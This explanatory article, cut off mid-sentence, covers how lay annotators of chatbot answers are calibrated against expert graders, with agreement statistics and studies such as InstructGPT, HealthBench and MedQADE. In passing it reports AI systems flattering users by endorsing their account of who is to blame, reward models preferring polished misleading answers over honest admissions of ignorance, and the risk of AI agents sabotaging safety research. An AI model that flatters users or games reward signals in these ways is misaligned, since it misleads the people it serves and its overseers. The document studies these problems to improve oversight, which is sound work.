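# Calibrating non-expert labellers of AI outputs against expert graders

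## Who rates AI responses, and why lay and expert ratings differ

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what the models write. These people are called annotators, or labellers, and each judgement is a label. Many are lay annotators, meaning they have no professional training in the subject of the answers they judge, such as medicine, law or tax. Expert graders have that training, and their ratings serve as the standard.

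Lay annotators and expert graders often rate the same response differently. But experts such as doctors also disagree with each other, so not all of the difference is due to the lay annotators. The rating gap is the amount by which lay–expert disagreement exceeds disagreement among experts. The expert ceiling is the level of agreement that experts reach with one another, and it makes little sense to require more than that from lay annotators.

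### What a label is and what it is for

A label is usually a score, a yes-or-no flag, or a choice between answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used all three to build and test InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Their labellers scored overall quality from 1 to 7, flagged faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, and ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking is efficient because one ordering of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

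Those choices feed a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a number, r, and the difference between two numbers yields the predicted chance that a labeller picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts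 in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adding a penalty that kept the model from moving too far from its starting point.

The number r measures how much annotators like an answer, and the formula has no term for whether the answer is true. If annotators like confident answers that give a wrong dose, training will reward such answers.

Developers also use labels to test a finished model. Annotators compare its answers with an older model's, and the developer counts how often they prefer the new model's. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. A mistaken label at this stage can mislead the people deciding whether to release the model, though it doesn't affect the model itself.

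Lay ratings are also used to check a model judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs in place of a person. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowd workers rated 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, agreed with the workers' average score at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A typical worker agreed with the average of the other workers at only 0.32. When the researchers reviewed the disputed cases, they tended to side with o3, and they suggested that the workers lacked knowledge of the subject or had spent too little time. This makes it hard to certify a judge with lay labels, because a disagreement may be the workers' error.

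### Who does the labelling

The workforce is large, and much of it works with the labs only indirectly. Some 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people.

AI labs also use specialists, not just general workers, to rate responses. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, a physician who formerly taught emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades medical answers through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI labs. Chiao draws her questions from decades of practice, wording some as a worried parent would and others in the jargon of an intake form. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a rubric (a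 list of criteria), and grade the replies against it. Chiao finds some replies misleading and others alarmist or not quite safe.

Expert graders are expensive and in short supply. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on pay for AI training, says Mercor advertises rates of $110 to $250 an hour for doctors. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand from the labs is three to four times what the company can supply.

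An hour of a doctor's time therefore costs between four and twenty times as much as an hour of simple labelling. This is the main reason to calibrate lay annotators. If doctors were plentiful at $20 an hour, it would be easier to have them label everything. Since they aren't, it makes sense for doctors to produce the reference labels, against which a programme compares everyone else's ratings, and for lay annotators to do most of the labelling.

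### Three causes of the gap

Sometimes the annotator lacks the knowledge to see an error. For example, an answer tells a patient on the blood thinner warfarin to take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and an annotator who doesn't know that the combination raises the risk of bleeding marks it as helpful. Telling this annotator to be careful won't help, so the programme has to supply the missing fact or send the item to somebody who knows it.

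In other cases the annotator sees the problem but applies a different standard. Suppose a model's answer about a feverish two-month-old includes the advice to ring a doctor "if it doesn't improve". The annotator takes off one point for vagueness, while a paediatrician would fail the answer. The annotator needs clear guidance on how heavily to penalise the fault, with examples and practice, rather than a medical lecture. Standards can also change within a project. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same person could correctly rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

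Ratings can also differ because annotators are careless or inconsistent. An annotator who knows the daily limit for paracetamol may skim a long answer and approve it even though it recommends twice as much. The remedies are ordinary quality control: hidden test items, second opinions, reasonable pay and time, and, as a last resort, dismissal. Experts can be careless too. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint for *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, which is partly why it requires time-tracking software.

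A manager can often tell the causes apart by asking the annotator to look again and explain the score. An annotator who still cannot find the error lacks knowledge, one who identifies it but defends the score has a different standard, and one who admits the mistake was careless. These causes can overlap. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The workers did not know the links were dead, but they could have found out by clicking them.

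Taking a vote among several annotators only partly helps. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeller. Voting can correct a mistake that only one labeller makes, but not one that all three make because none of them has heard of the warfarin problem.

### What the labs did between 2019 and 2022

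Most of the detailed public evidence on how labs chose their annotators comes from a few papers that are now several years old. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. The labellers made the same choice as the researchers 38% of the time on Reddit summaries and 44% of the time on a sentiment task, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). For quality control, the team's vendor, Scale, mixed benchmark items, now known as gold items, into the ordinary work. Despite this, the resulting model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

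Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this. They did many comparisons themselves, hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements before writing instructions. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some items they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who met minimums for speed and agreement stayed on. They had a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disputed items. The team drew 10–20% of each person's questions from a common pool so that it could compare labellers. It also repeated one standard kind of comparison in most batches to detect drift, and the labellers' preferences on it stayed roughly constant.

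On a subset of comparisons between two summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing gives 50% here, so the raw figures exaggerate the progress since 2019. A rough correction is to measure agreement as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. By that measure, labellers' agreement with researchers rose from about 17% on the 2019 summaries to 54%. Researchers' agreement with each other was a little under half both times, so labellers now agreed with researchers about as well as researchers agreed with each other.

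The result is encouraging but has two limits. First, the team changed its models, its data collection and how it worked with labellers at the same time, so we can't tell which change produced it. Second, the task needed no specialist knowledge. The researchers kept only posts from forums that the general public could understand, and each post contained everything a labeller needed. The researchers were the authority because they had defined the task. The result suggests that training can teach labellers a standard, and perhaps some care, but it is not evidence that training can substitute for a medical education.

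For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They checked how often candidates agreed with researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% for each. They also scored candidates' own answers to delicate prompts, with a target of 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. The final choice was subjective. The screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that had taken no screening test. Since the test selected for sensitivity to harm, this gap doesn't mean that screening failed, but it does show that agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they are right.

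By contrast, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic picked out the roughly 20 crowd workers who were producing about 80% of the data and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter workers by agreement and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor.

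Those labels still produced a useful model. Anthropic's reward model picked the better answer in 86% of a separate set of test comparisons, where people average 75%. Stiennon and colleagues also found that dropping the labellers with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model. Scattered errors seem to cancel out over tens of thousands of labels, but errors that most annotators share cannot, and the Anthropic model's worst failures look like the result of shared errors. In all three comparisons where it was confidently wrong, it scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the polished answers gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270, when it is 538. However, the researchers wrote that answer by hand and the model had trained only on machine-written text, so unfamiliar material may partly explain the failure.

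Disclosure since then has been patchy. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025), which scores developers on what they make public, found that most or all of them remained opaque about data labour. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), with training data among the weakest areas. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that records company policies, reproduces a clause from it that lists the workers' tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and commits Anthropic to platforms with fair pay and safe conditions. The clause gives no selection criteria or agreement rate.

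### The UK AI Security Institute's statement of the problem

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that every stage of training and oversight depends on human judgement, and that researchers have barely examined the psychology behind it. They name five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they face "expertise-limited verification". The warfarin case is an example of the last, because the supervisor lacks the knowledge needed to check the work. Of the other bottlenecks, conflicting values overlap with differing standards, and limited attention overlaps with carelessness.

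The three causes do not fully account for the effects of context. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, cites decades of findings that irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices, that a first number pulls later estimates towards it, and that people stop searching once an option seems good enough. Researchers have rarely applied this work to the rating of open-ended text. Some ratings that seem to reflect an annotator's poor standards may therefore come from the order or format in which the answers appear.

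AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists several open problems related to these worries that experiments could address. One is whether a rater's stated confidence should affect how much a label counts. Another is whether it helps if raters discuss an item before scoring it, or take longer over it. It is also unclear whether non-experts can recognise a sound expert answer by its tone, as they sometimes can with human experts, and whether raters who get help from an AI system ignore it or follow it uncritically. Because these problems are still open, there is reason to question a vendor who presents any of them as settled practice.

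The agenda assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than any of its human raters. Specialists can also be at this disadvantage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing safety research to AI agents could leave researchers convinced that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent sabotages the work. A programme that rates medical or legal answers usually faces an easier problem. The lay annotator may be unable to spot an error, but for many questions a doctor or lawyer can, and the programme can measure how much their ratings differ.

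## Building the set of expert ratings to calibrate against

To find out how much lay annotators' ratings differ from those of doctors or lawyers, a programme first needs some responses that those experts have rated. The final rating of each response is its reference label. The programme uses these responses to teach annotators, check their daily work and test whether they have improved. A wrong reference label does more harm than an ordinary wrong label because annotators learn to repeat it.

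### Choosing experts and collecting their ratings

The experts' knowledge has to fit the items they rate, and "doctor" is usually too broad a category. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on language models built at the information company Thomson Reuters, advises recruiting by sub-specialty. A good cardiologist may misjudge an answer about cancer, and a good tax lawyer may misjudge one about securities. Sub-specialists are scarce, so it is worth checking that enough of them exist before fixing the project's scope.

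Job titles also need checking. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, required at least four years' experience, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Its experts averaged 14 years in the job.

At least two experts should then rate each item without seeing each other's scores, because once they have talked, nobody can tell what each would have said alone. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) kept the number of ratings down for MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German medical exam questions with five AI answers to each. All ten of their physicians rated a shared core of 200 questions, which allows comparison across the whole panel. Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600 questions, and a third rated any answer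 those two left undecided. This took about 9,200 question ratings plus the tie-breaks, compared with 38,000 if all ten had rated every question.

The physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, they would have guessed at some of those ratings.

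Shared items can also reveal an expert whose ratings differ markedly from the others'. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) had six medical experts rate 200 items each, 15 of them common to all, and removed one expert whose ratings on the common items stood out. Fifteen items is little evidence for excluding an expert, and removing outliers may not reduce disagreement much. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judge whether chatbot answers to health questions meet written criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians for *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), disagreement fell by 0.06 of a percentage point.

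Experts should write down the reason for each score as they give it. An annotator learns very little from a score of 2 out of 5, but can check for the same problem next time if the expert wrote "doesn't mention the bleeding risk". Reasons that experts supply later may be less reliable. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had already scored AI-written business proposals to describe their criteria. When the researchers gave a small language model these criteria as well as information about each expert's background, it predicted the scores of seven of the nine experts less accurately than with the background alone. Lin and colleagues suspect that experts cannot put all of their judgement into words, and that some of the explanations were rationalisations. People may learn from stated criteria better than that model did, but asking for reasons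 at the time takes little extra effort.

The next step is to settle the disagreements. Chen and colleagues send only the disputed items back to the experts, and a neutral expert breaks any deadlock so that the label doesn't go to whoever argues longest. If reasonable experts still differ after that, the item should be marked as contested.

### Turning several ratings into one label

Suppose three paediatricians score an answer about a feverish baby 2, 2 and 5 out of 5. A programme that hires only one of them gets either a 2 or a 5, with no sign that a colleague would disagree. The same expert might not even give the same score twice. When Lin and colleagues had experts re-rate proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, although the rest moved by only one point. The paper doesn't report how many cases the experts re-rated, and the percentages are consistent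 with as few as eight, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

The average of the three scores is 3, which none of the paediatricians gave. It suggests that the answer is mediocre, when the paediatricians may disagree about whether it is dangerous. Averaging can also hide a fault in the set-up. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100% among annotators who had used different rubrics. An average of 50% would have hidden the difference in their standards.

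A majority vote gives 2 and discards the rating of the third paediatrician, who may have noticed something the others missed. It can also make a label look more secure than it is. In the larger part of MedQADE, 2,770 of 18,000 answers had no majority after the first two ratings. An extra physician's rating settled 2,537 of them, but when the only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", a third vote always breaks a tie. The extra ratings also created 120 new ties, which can only have happened where the earlier label rested on one physician's verdict. In the end, 2.0% of all MedQADE answers had no label, though about 15% of those in the larger part had started without a majority.

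Discussion is the only one of these methods that lets an expert correct a mistake. But the agreed label doesn't show who persuaded whom, or whether the persuasion came from evidence or seniority. Chen and colleagues prefer discussed labels to both majority votes and single raters, based on experience rather than an experiment. Their approach seems the best default for disputed items, provided that the programme keeps every original score next to the final one, so that later users can see, for example, that a final score of 2 began as 2, 2 and 5.

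### How much experts disagree about AI outputs

The original scores also supply the expert ceiling. Published figures for it run from 55% to well over 80%, but they are hard to compare because guessing produces more agreement on some tasks than on others. The table therefore applies the previous section's rough correction, the share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. (The statistic called kappa, which the next section explains, works in the same way.)

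| Study | What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Expected from guessing | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short exam answer is correct | 84.1% | about 59% | 61% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a health answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | about 65% | 36% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work is better | 70.8% | about 56% | 34% |
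| Hwang and colleagues | Which research report is better | 55.0% | about 33% | 33% |

The guessing figures for the last two rows assume that "first", "second" and "tie" are equally likely. If ties are rare, the GDPval share rises to about 42%. Even so, experts' agreement on long, open-ended work is only a third to two-fifths of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

MedQADE's physicians did better, but their job was easier because each answer filled a single gap in a sentence and they could see a reference answer. They barely agreed when they rated how difficult the questions were (0.208, where 0 is chance).

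Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's own analysis, which they cite, put agreement between physicians at 55–75%. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh or lenient doctors were not the main cause. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Some of that remainder may be physicians' inconsistency with themselves, which can't be measured in HealthBench because no physician rated the same case twice. In an older study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A programme can measure this inconsistency by giving some items to the same expert again a few weeks later.

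The 55.0% in the last row comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), in which five paid experts ranked AI-written reports on scientific questions, mostly in computer science. It counts cases where one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner as disagreements. The paper also reports 82.9% agreement with half credit for these cases, but half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so the 82.9% seems to be based on full credit. Half credit, which GDPval uses, would give about 69%, very close to GDPval's result.

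Hwang and colleagues also compared near-field experts, who judged questions close to their field, with specialists, who judged questions they had written on topics they knew intimately. The near-field experts' preferences matched a model judge's 65.0% of the time, and the specialists' matched 57.3% of the time. These figures don't measure agreement between experts, and the gap could easily be chance, since they come from 60 and 75 comparisons respectively and each has a margin of error of 11 to 12 points. In a follow-up, the researchers showed experts the model's opposing judgement on whether a passage was relevant. Near-field experts deferred to the model more often, while specialists tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists for judgements that need deep knowledge, and near-field experts for predicting what a general user would think.

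Some 2026 studies report much higher agreement. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders' scores for AI-built financial models had a correlation of 0.986 with one another and 0.965 with the lead expert's. But correlation ignores constant differences, so a grader who always scored ten points lower than a colleague would still correlate perfectly. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave AI summaries of court judgments identical scores between 64.3% and 100% of the time, depending on which quality they were scoring. Most items received the same high score, so a lay annotator who gave everything full marks would also have looked like an expert.

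The ceiling therefore depends on the items and shifts as models change. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Hwang and colleagues also got higher agreement when they compared three systems of clearly different quality. A programme that starts rating a better model should measure the ceiling again, or it may blame its annotators for a drop in agreement that experts would show too.

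Agreement rates also depend on what each rater is compared with. A MedQADE physician agreed with another physician 84.1% of the time, but with the consensus of the other nine 88.3% of the time, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual errors. If a programme scores lay annotators against a panel's consensus, the right ceiling is the rate at which one expert agrees with the consensus of the rest of the panel. Using the lower rate between pairs of experts would make lay annotators look closer to experts than they are.

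A rater can exceed this ceiling, agreeing with experts more than the experts agree with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked 3,000 HealthBench examples using a score that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 for agreement with physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 with one another. A rater can do this by reliably giving the typical expert's verdict, without knowing more medicine than the experts do.

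### Whether to teach contested items

The main reason to include contested items in the teaching set is that annotators will meet borderline answers at work. Almost anyone can learn to fail an answer that every doctor would fail. Annotators trained only on such answers would be too confident when judging borderline ones, and wouldn't know that doctors disagree about them.

A gold item has one accepted answer, so when experts disagree, the accepted answer is that of whichever expert prevailed. An annotator who agrees with the other doctor is marked wrong and learns the prevailing expert's preference as medical fact. One of Hwang and colleagues' experts, for example, cared most about whether a report was relevant and complete, while another put much more weight on whether the citations supported the claims. Lin and colleagues argue that differences like these can reflect legitimate diversity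 in professional judgement, and that a single stable standard may not exist.

However, physicians can disagree even when the subject itself isn't ambiguous. In a separate group process, physicians had sorted some of HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was unsettled and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Perhaps unsettled medicine adds little disagreement because doctors can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they don't know the truth. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation, so the cause of most disputes is still unknown.

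It makes sense to try repairing a contested item first. If the experts disagree about a dose because the question omits the patient's age, adding the age may end the dispute. Items that stay contested belong in the teaching set as unscored examples, with both opinions and the reasons for each. The one exception is an item that the programme settles by policy. For example, it may require any answer about a feverish baby to recommend urgent care, even though some paediatricians disagree. It can then score annotators on that rule, as long as it tells them that the rule is its own policy.

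### Splitting the set and deciding its size

The finished set has three uses, teaching, monitoring and testing, and no item should serve more than one. Annotators study the teaching items along with their labels and reasons. Monitoring items are items with expert ratings hidden in ordinary work. Annotators don't see the test items until the programme measures whether training has worked. Philipp and colleagues warn that their result for the best combination of model judges may be too optimistic, because they picked the combination on the same 200 questions they used to score it. All the answers to a question should also be kept in the same group, because anyone who has studied one of the five answers to a MedQADE question will find the other four easier to rate.

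Each part needs good, bad and borderline answers from every subject the annotators will cover. Adding extra difficult items is reasonable, as MedQADE did by drawing 80% of its questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word. But agreement on such a set doesn't show how often people agree in ordinary work. Contested items should stay in the test part, with their results reported separately, because dropping them would make both lay annotators and experts look better than they are.

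The size of the test part depends on how precise the answer has to be. If annotators match the reference label on a share p of n items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 70% agreement on 100 items, this formula gives a margin of 9 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. That is too imprecise to tell whether an improvement from 70% to 75% is real. With 400 items the margin is about 4.5 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 900 items. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) applies the same formula to 95.37% agreement between a model judge and trained annotators on 3,864 items, and gets a margin of 0.66 points.

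The formula treats items as independent, but five answers to the same question are not independent. Philipp and colleagues therefore resampled whole questions when they estimated their margins of error. Those margins still account only for the choice of questions, although a different panel of physicians might also have given different labels.

Results for individual subjects need far more items. According to *MDIA* (2026), HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 tasks drawn from 15,079 conversations and covers 26 specialties. That is about 20 tasks per specialty, and at 70% agreement the margin on 20 items is 20 points. A programme needs hundreds of items each in cardiology and paediatrics to tell whether its annotators are worse at cardiology.

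Cost usually limits how many items experts can rate. Comparing two pieces of work in GDPval took an expert over an hour on average. At that pace, two doctors each rating 400 items would need at least 800 hours between them, which would cost $88,000 to $200,000 at Mercor's advertised rates for doctors. If each item took six minutes, the cost would be a tenth of that.

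## Measuring the gap between lay and expert ratings

A programme measures the gap by having lay annotators rate responses without seeing their existing reference labels, then comparing the ratings with those labels. Several statistics can summarise the comparison, and the same ratings can score well on one and poorly on another. The statistics also differ in which causes of the gap they can reveal: missing knowledge, a different standard or carelessness.

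To measure the gap between lay and expert ratings, both groups have to answer the same questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated 90 chatbot answers to patients' questions. The physicians' scores clearly separated the three chatbots, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. But the physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness and how easy the answers were to understand and act on. The lay people may have been right that all the answers were easy to understand. Nobody asked them about accuracy, so the study can't show how many errors they would have missed.

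### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose experts flag 60 of 200 responses as unsafe. Lay annotators flag 36 of those 60, and also 20 of the other 140.

| | Experts flagged | Experts didn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators flagged | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| Lay annotators didn't flag | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which both groups gave the same verdict. Here it is (36 + 120) / 200, or 78%. That is only 8 percentage points above the 70% an annotator would score by flagging nothing.

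Kappa corrects for this. Like the figures in the previous section's table, it is the share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each group uses each label. Experts flag 30% of responses and lay annotators flag 28%, so if both flagged at random at these rates, they would both flag 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4% of responses and both pass 0.70 × 0.72 = 50.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 58.8%. Observed agreement is 78%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.47. For the annotator who flags nothing, observed and chance agreement are both 70%, so kappa is 0.

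Sensitivity and specificity distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, which neither of the previous figures does. Sensitivity is the share of expert-flagged responses that the annotators also flag, here 36 of 60, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the remaining responses that they correctly leave unflagged, here 120 of 140, or 86%. An annotator who flags nothing has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

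Mean bias is the average lay rating minus the average expert rating. In this example it is only −2 percentage points (28% for lay raters, 30% for experts), even though 44 labels are wrong, because the 24 misses and 20 false alarms nearly cancel out. A programme that needs only a total can sometimes correct that total for known error rates.

Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. If only 10 of 150 responses were unsafe, and the annotators caught 6 of them and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 140, their sensitivity and specificity would be the same as before, but agreement would rise to 84% and kappa would fall to 0.26. Philipp and colleagues found the same pattern among their physicians. On answers from two small models that got most of their exam questions wrong, the physicians' raw agreement was high but their chance-corrected agreement was lower. Kappa is therefore best reported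 with sensitivity, specificity and the share of responses that experts flagged.

Calculating sensitivity separately for each kind of fault can identify the cause of a gap, which percentage agreement and kappa don't do. For example, 30 of the 60 unsafe responses might contain a dangerous drug interaction, while the other 30 tell the patient to ignore an obvious emergency. If the annotators catch 9 of the first group and 27 of the second, they probably don't know the interactions. If they catch 18 of each, ignorance of drug interactions can't be the main problem.

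### Scores on a scale

On a 1-to-5 scale, a lay score of 3 is a smaller mistake than a 5 when the expert gave a 2. Plain kappa treats both simply as disagreements. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, usually the square of the difference, so being one point out costs 1 and being three points out costs 9:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

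The chance penalty is the average penalty when lay and expert scores are paired at random. Suppose experts score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an annotator scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never agree, so plain kappa is −0.23. But the annotator has ranked the responses in the same order as the experts, and weighted kappa is 0.71. Mean bias is +1 because the annotator scores every response one point too high. A steady bias like this usually suggests that the annotator is using a different standard from the experts. If the bias appears only on answers with technical errors, the annotator more likely lacks the relevant knowledge.

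The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is useful for measuring how well several annotators agree among themselves. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses:

ICC = variation between responses / (variation between responses + variation between raters + leftover variation)

Variation between raters comes from some being consistently harsher than others. The remaining variation includes carelessness and differences of opinion about particular responses. A low intraclass correlation (ICC) among lay annotators suggests that they are careless or that the criteria are vague. A high ICC with poor agreement with experts suggests that the lay annotators are making the same mistake, because they lack knowledge or share a standard that differs from the experts'.

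This formula gives the reliability of a single rater. The average of k raters is more reliable, with a reliability of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). Researchers should state which version they use, because a single-rater ICC of 0.30 becomes 0.68 for the average of five raters, even though the individual raters are no more reliable.

### What lay raters miss in emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied how AI models respond to people in distress. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. A rubric covered nine behaviours in three groups. "Soothe" meant comforting the user, "Reframe" meant offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" meant agreeing with the user's account of who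 was to blame and why. "They clearly don't respect you" is an example of Endorse, because it presents a guess about somebody's motives as fact.

Raters first decided whether each behaviour was present and, if so, scored its severity from 1 to 4. This makes it easier to separate disagreements about presence from disagreements about severity. A rater who marks a behaviour absent has missed it or doesn't think it counts, while one who marks it mild has seen it but judged its severity differently.

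The lay raters were 94 American adults recruited online. Each read one post and its three replies, so each of the 90 replies received about three lay ratings. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme independently rated 60 of the same replies. The researchers chose those 60 replies to include plenty of strong and weak endorsement.

| Who is compared | Statistic | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
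|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lay rater with another | ICC | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | Weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One expert with the other | Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Majority of lay raters against cases both experts agreed on | Sensitivity | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Same | Specificity | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The paper's main finding is that lay raters caught only 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had confirmed. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters' sensitivity for Reframe is only seven points higher, so the data don't firmly show that endorsement is harder to spot than reframing.

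The experts also had trouble with endorsement. Their kappa was 0.40, with a margin of 0.04 to 0.64, and the lay average agreed with the expert average about as well as the experts agreed with each other. That measure shows no gap for Endorse, but gaps of 0.27 for Soothe and 0.18 for Reframe. The comparison favours the lay raters, because their scores were averaged while the experts were compared individually. The 60% figure is biased towards the experts. It counts only cases on which the two of them agreed, so neither could have missed any, and it isn't clear how many a third expert would have caught.

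Adding sensitivity to specificity and subtracting 100 gives 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect detection. The lay raters scored 45 for Soothe, 47 for Reframe and 46 for Endorse. In this small sample, they could tell whether each behaviour was present about equally well, but they were much more willing to say that a reply was soothing than that it endorsed the user's view. This seems to be at least partly because their standard for endorsement differed from the experts', which borderline examples might correct. The lay raters also applied their standard inconsistently. Their ICC was 0.08, so a programme would need to average about 27 lay ratings of each reply to reach a reliability of 0.7.

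Asking the lay raters which replies they liked would not have revealed that the friend version endorsed users' views more than the therapist version did across the full set of replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend version 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist version 2.78. They did notice some difference in style, identifying the persona 48% of the time, against 33% expected from guessing. Two model judges using the same rubric agreed with the expert average at 0.63 to 0.72.

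### Where crowd ratings of empathy part from expert ones

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied a similar skill with more expert ratings. They used 200 text conversations in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. People wrote all the supportive replies, so the results apply to AI replies only by inference. The conversations came from four sets of 50, each with its own framework (a list of questions and a rating scale), with 21 questions in all. Three experts, all co-authors, answered the same questions as the crowdworkers.

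The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58. Between the experts' median rating and the crowd's average it was 0.33, and between the experts' median and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.60. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, which doesn't match its own table.) The gap is therefore about 0.25 for a typical question, but it varies a great deal from one question to another:

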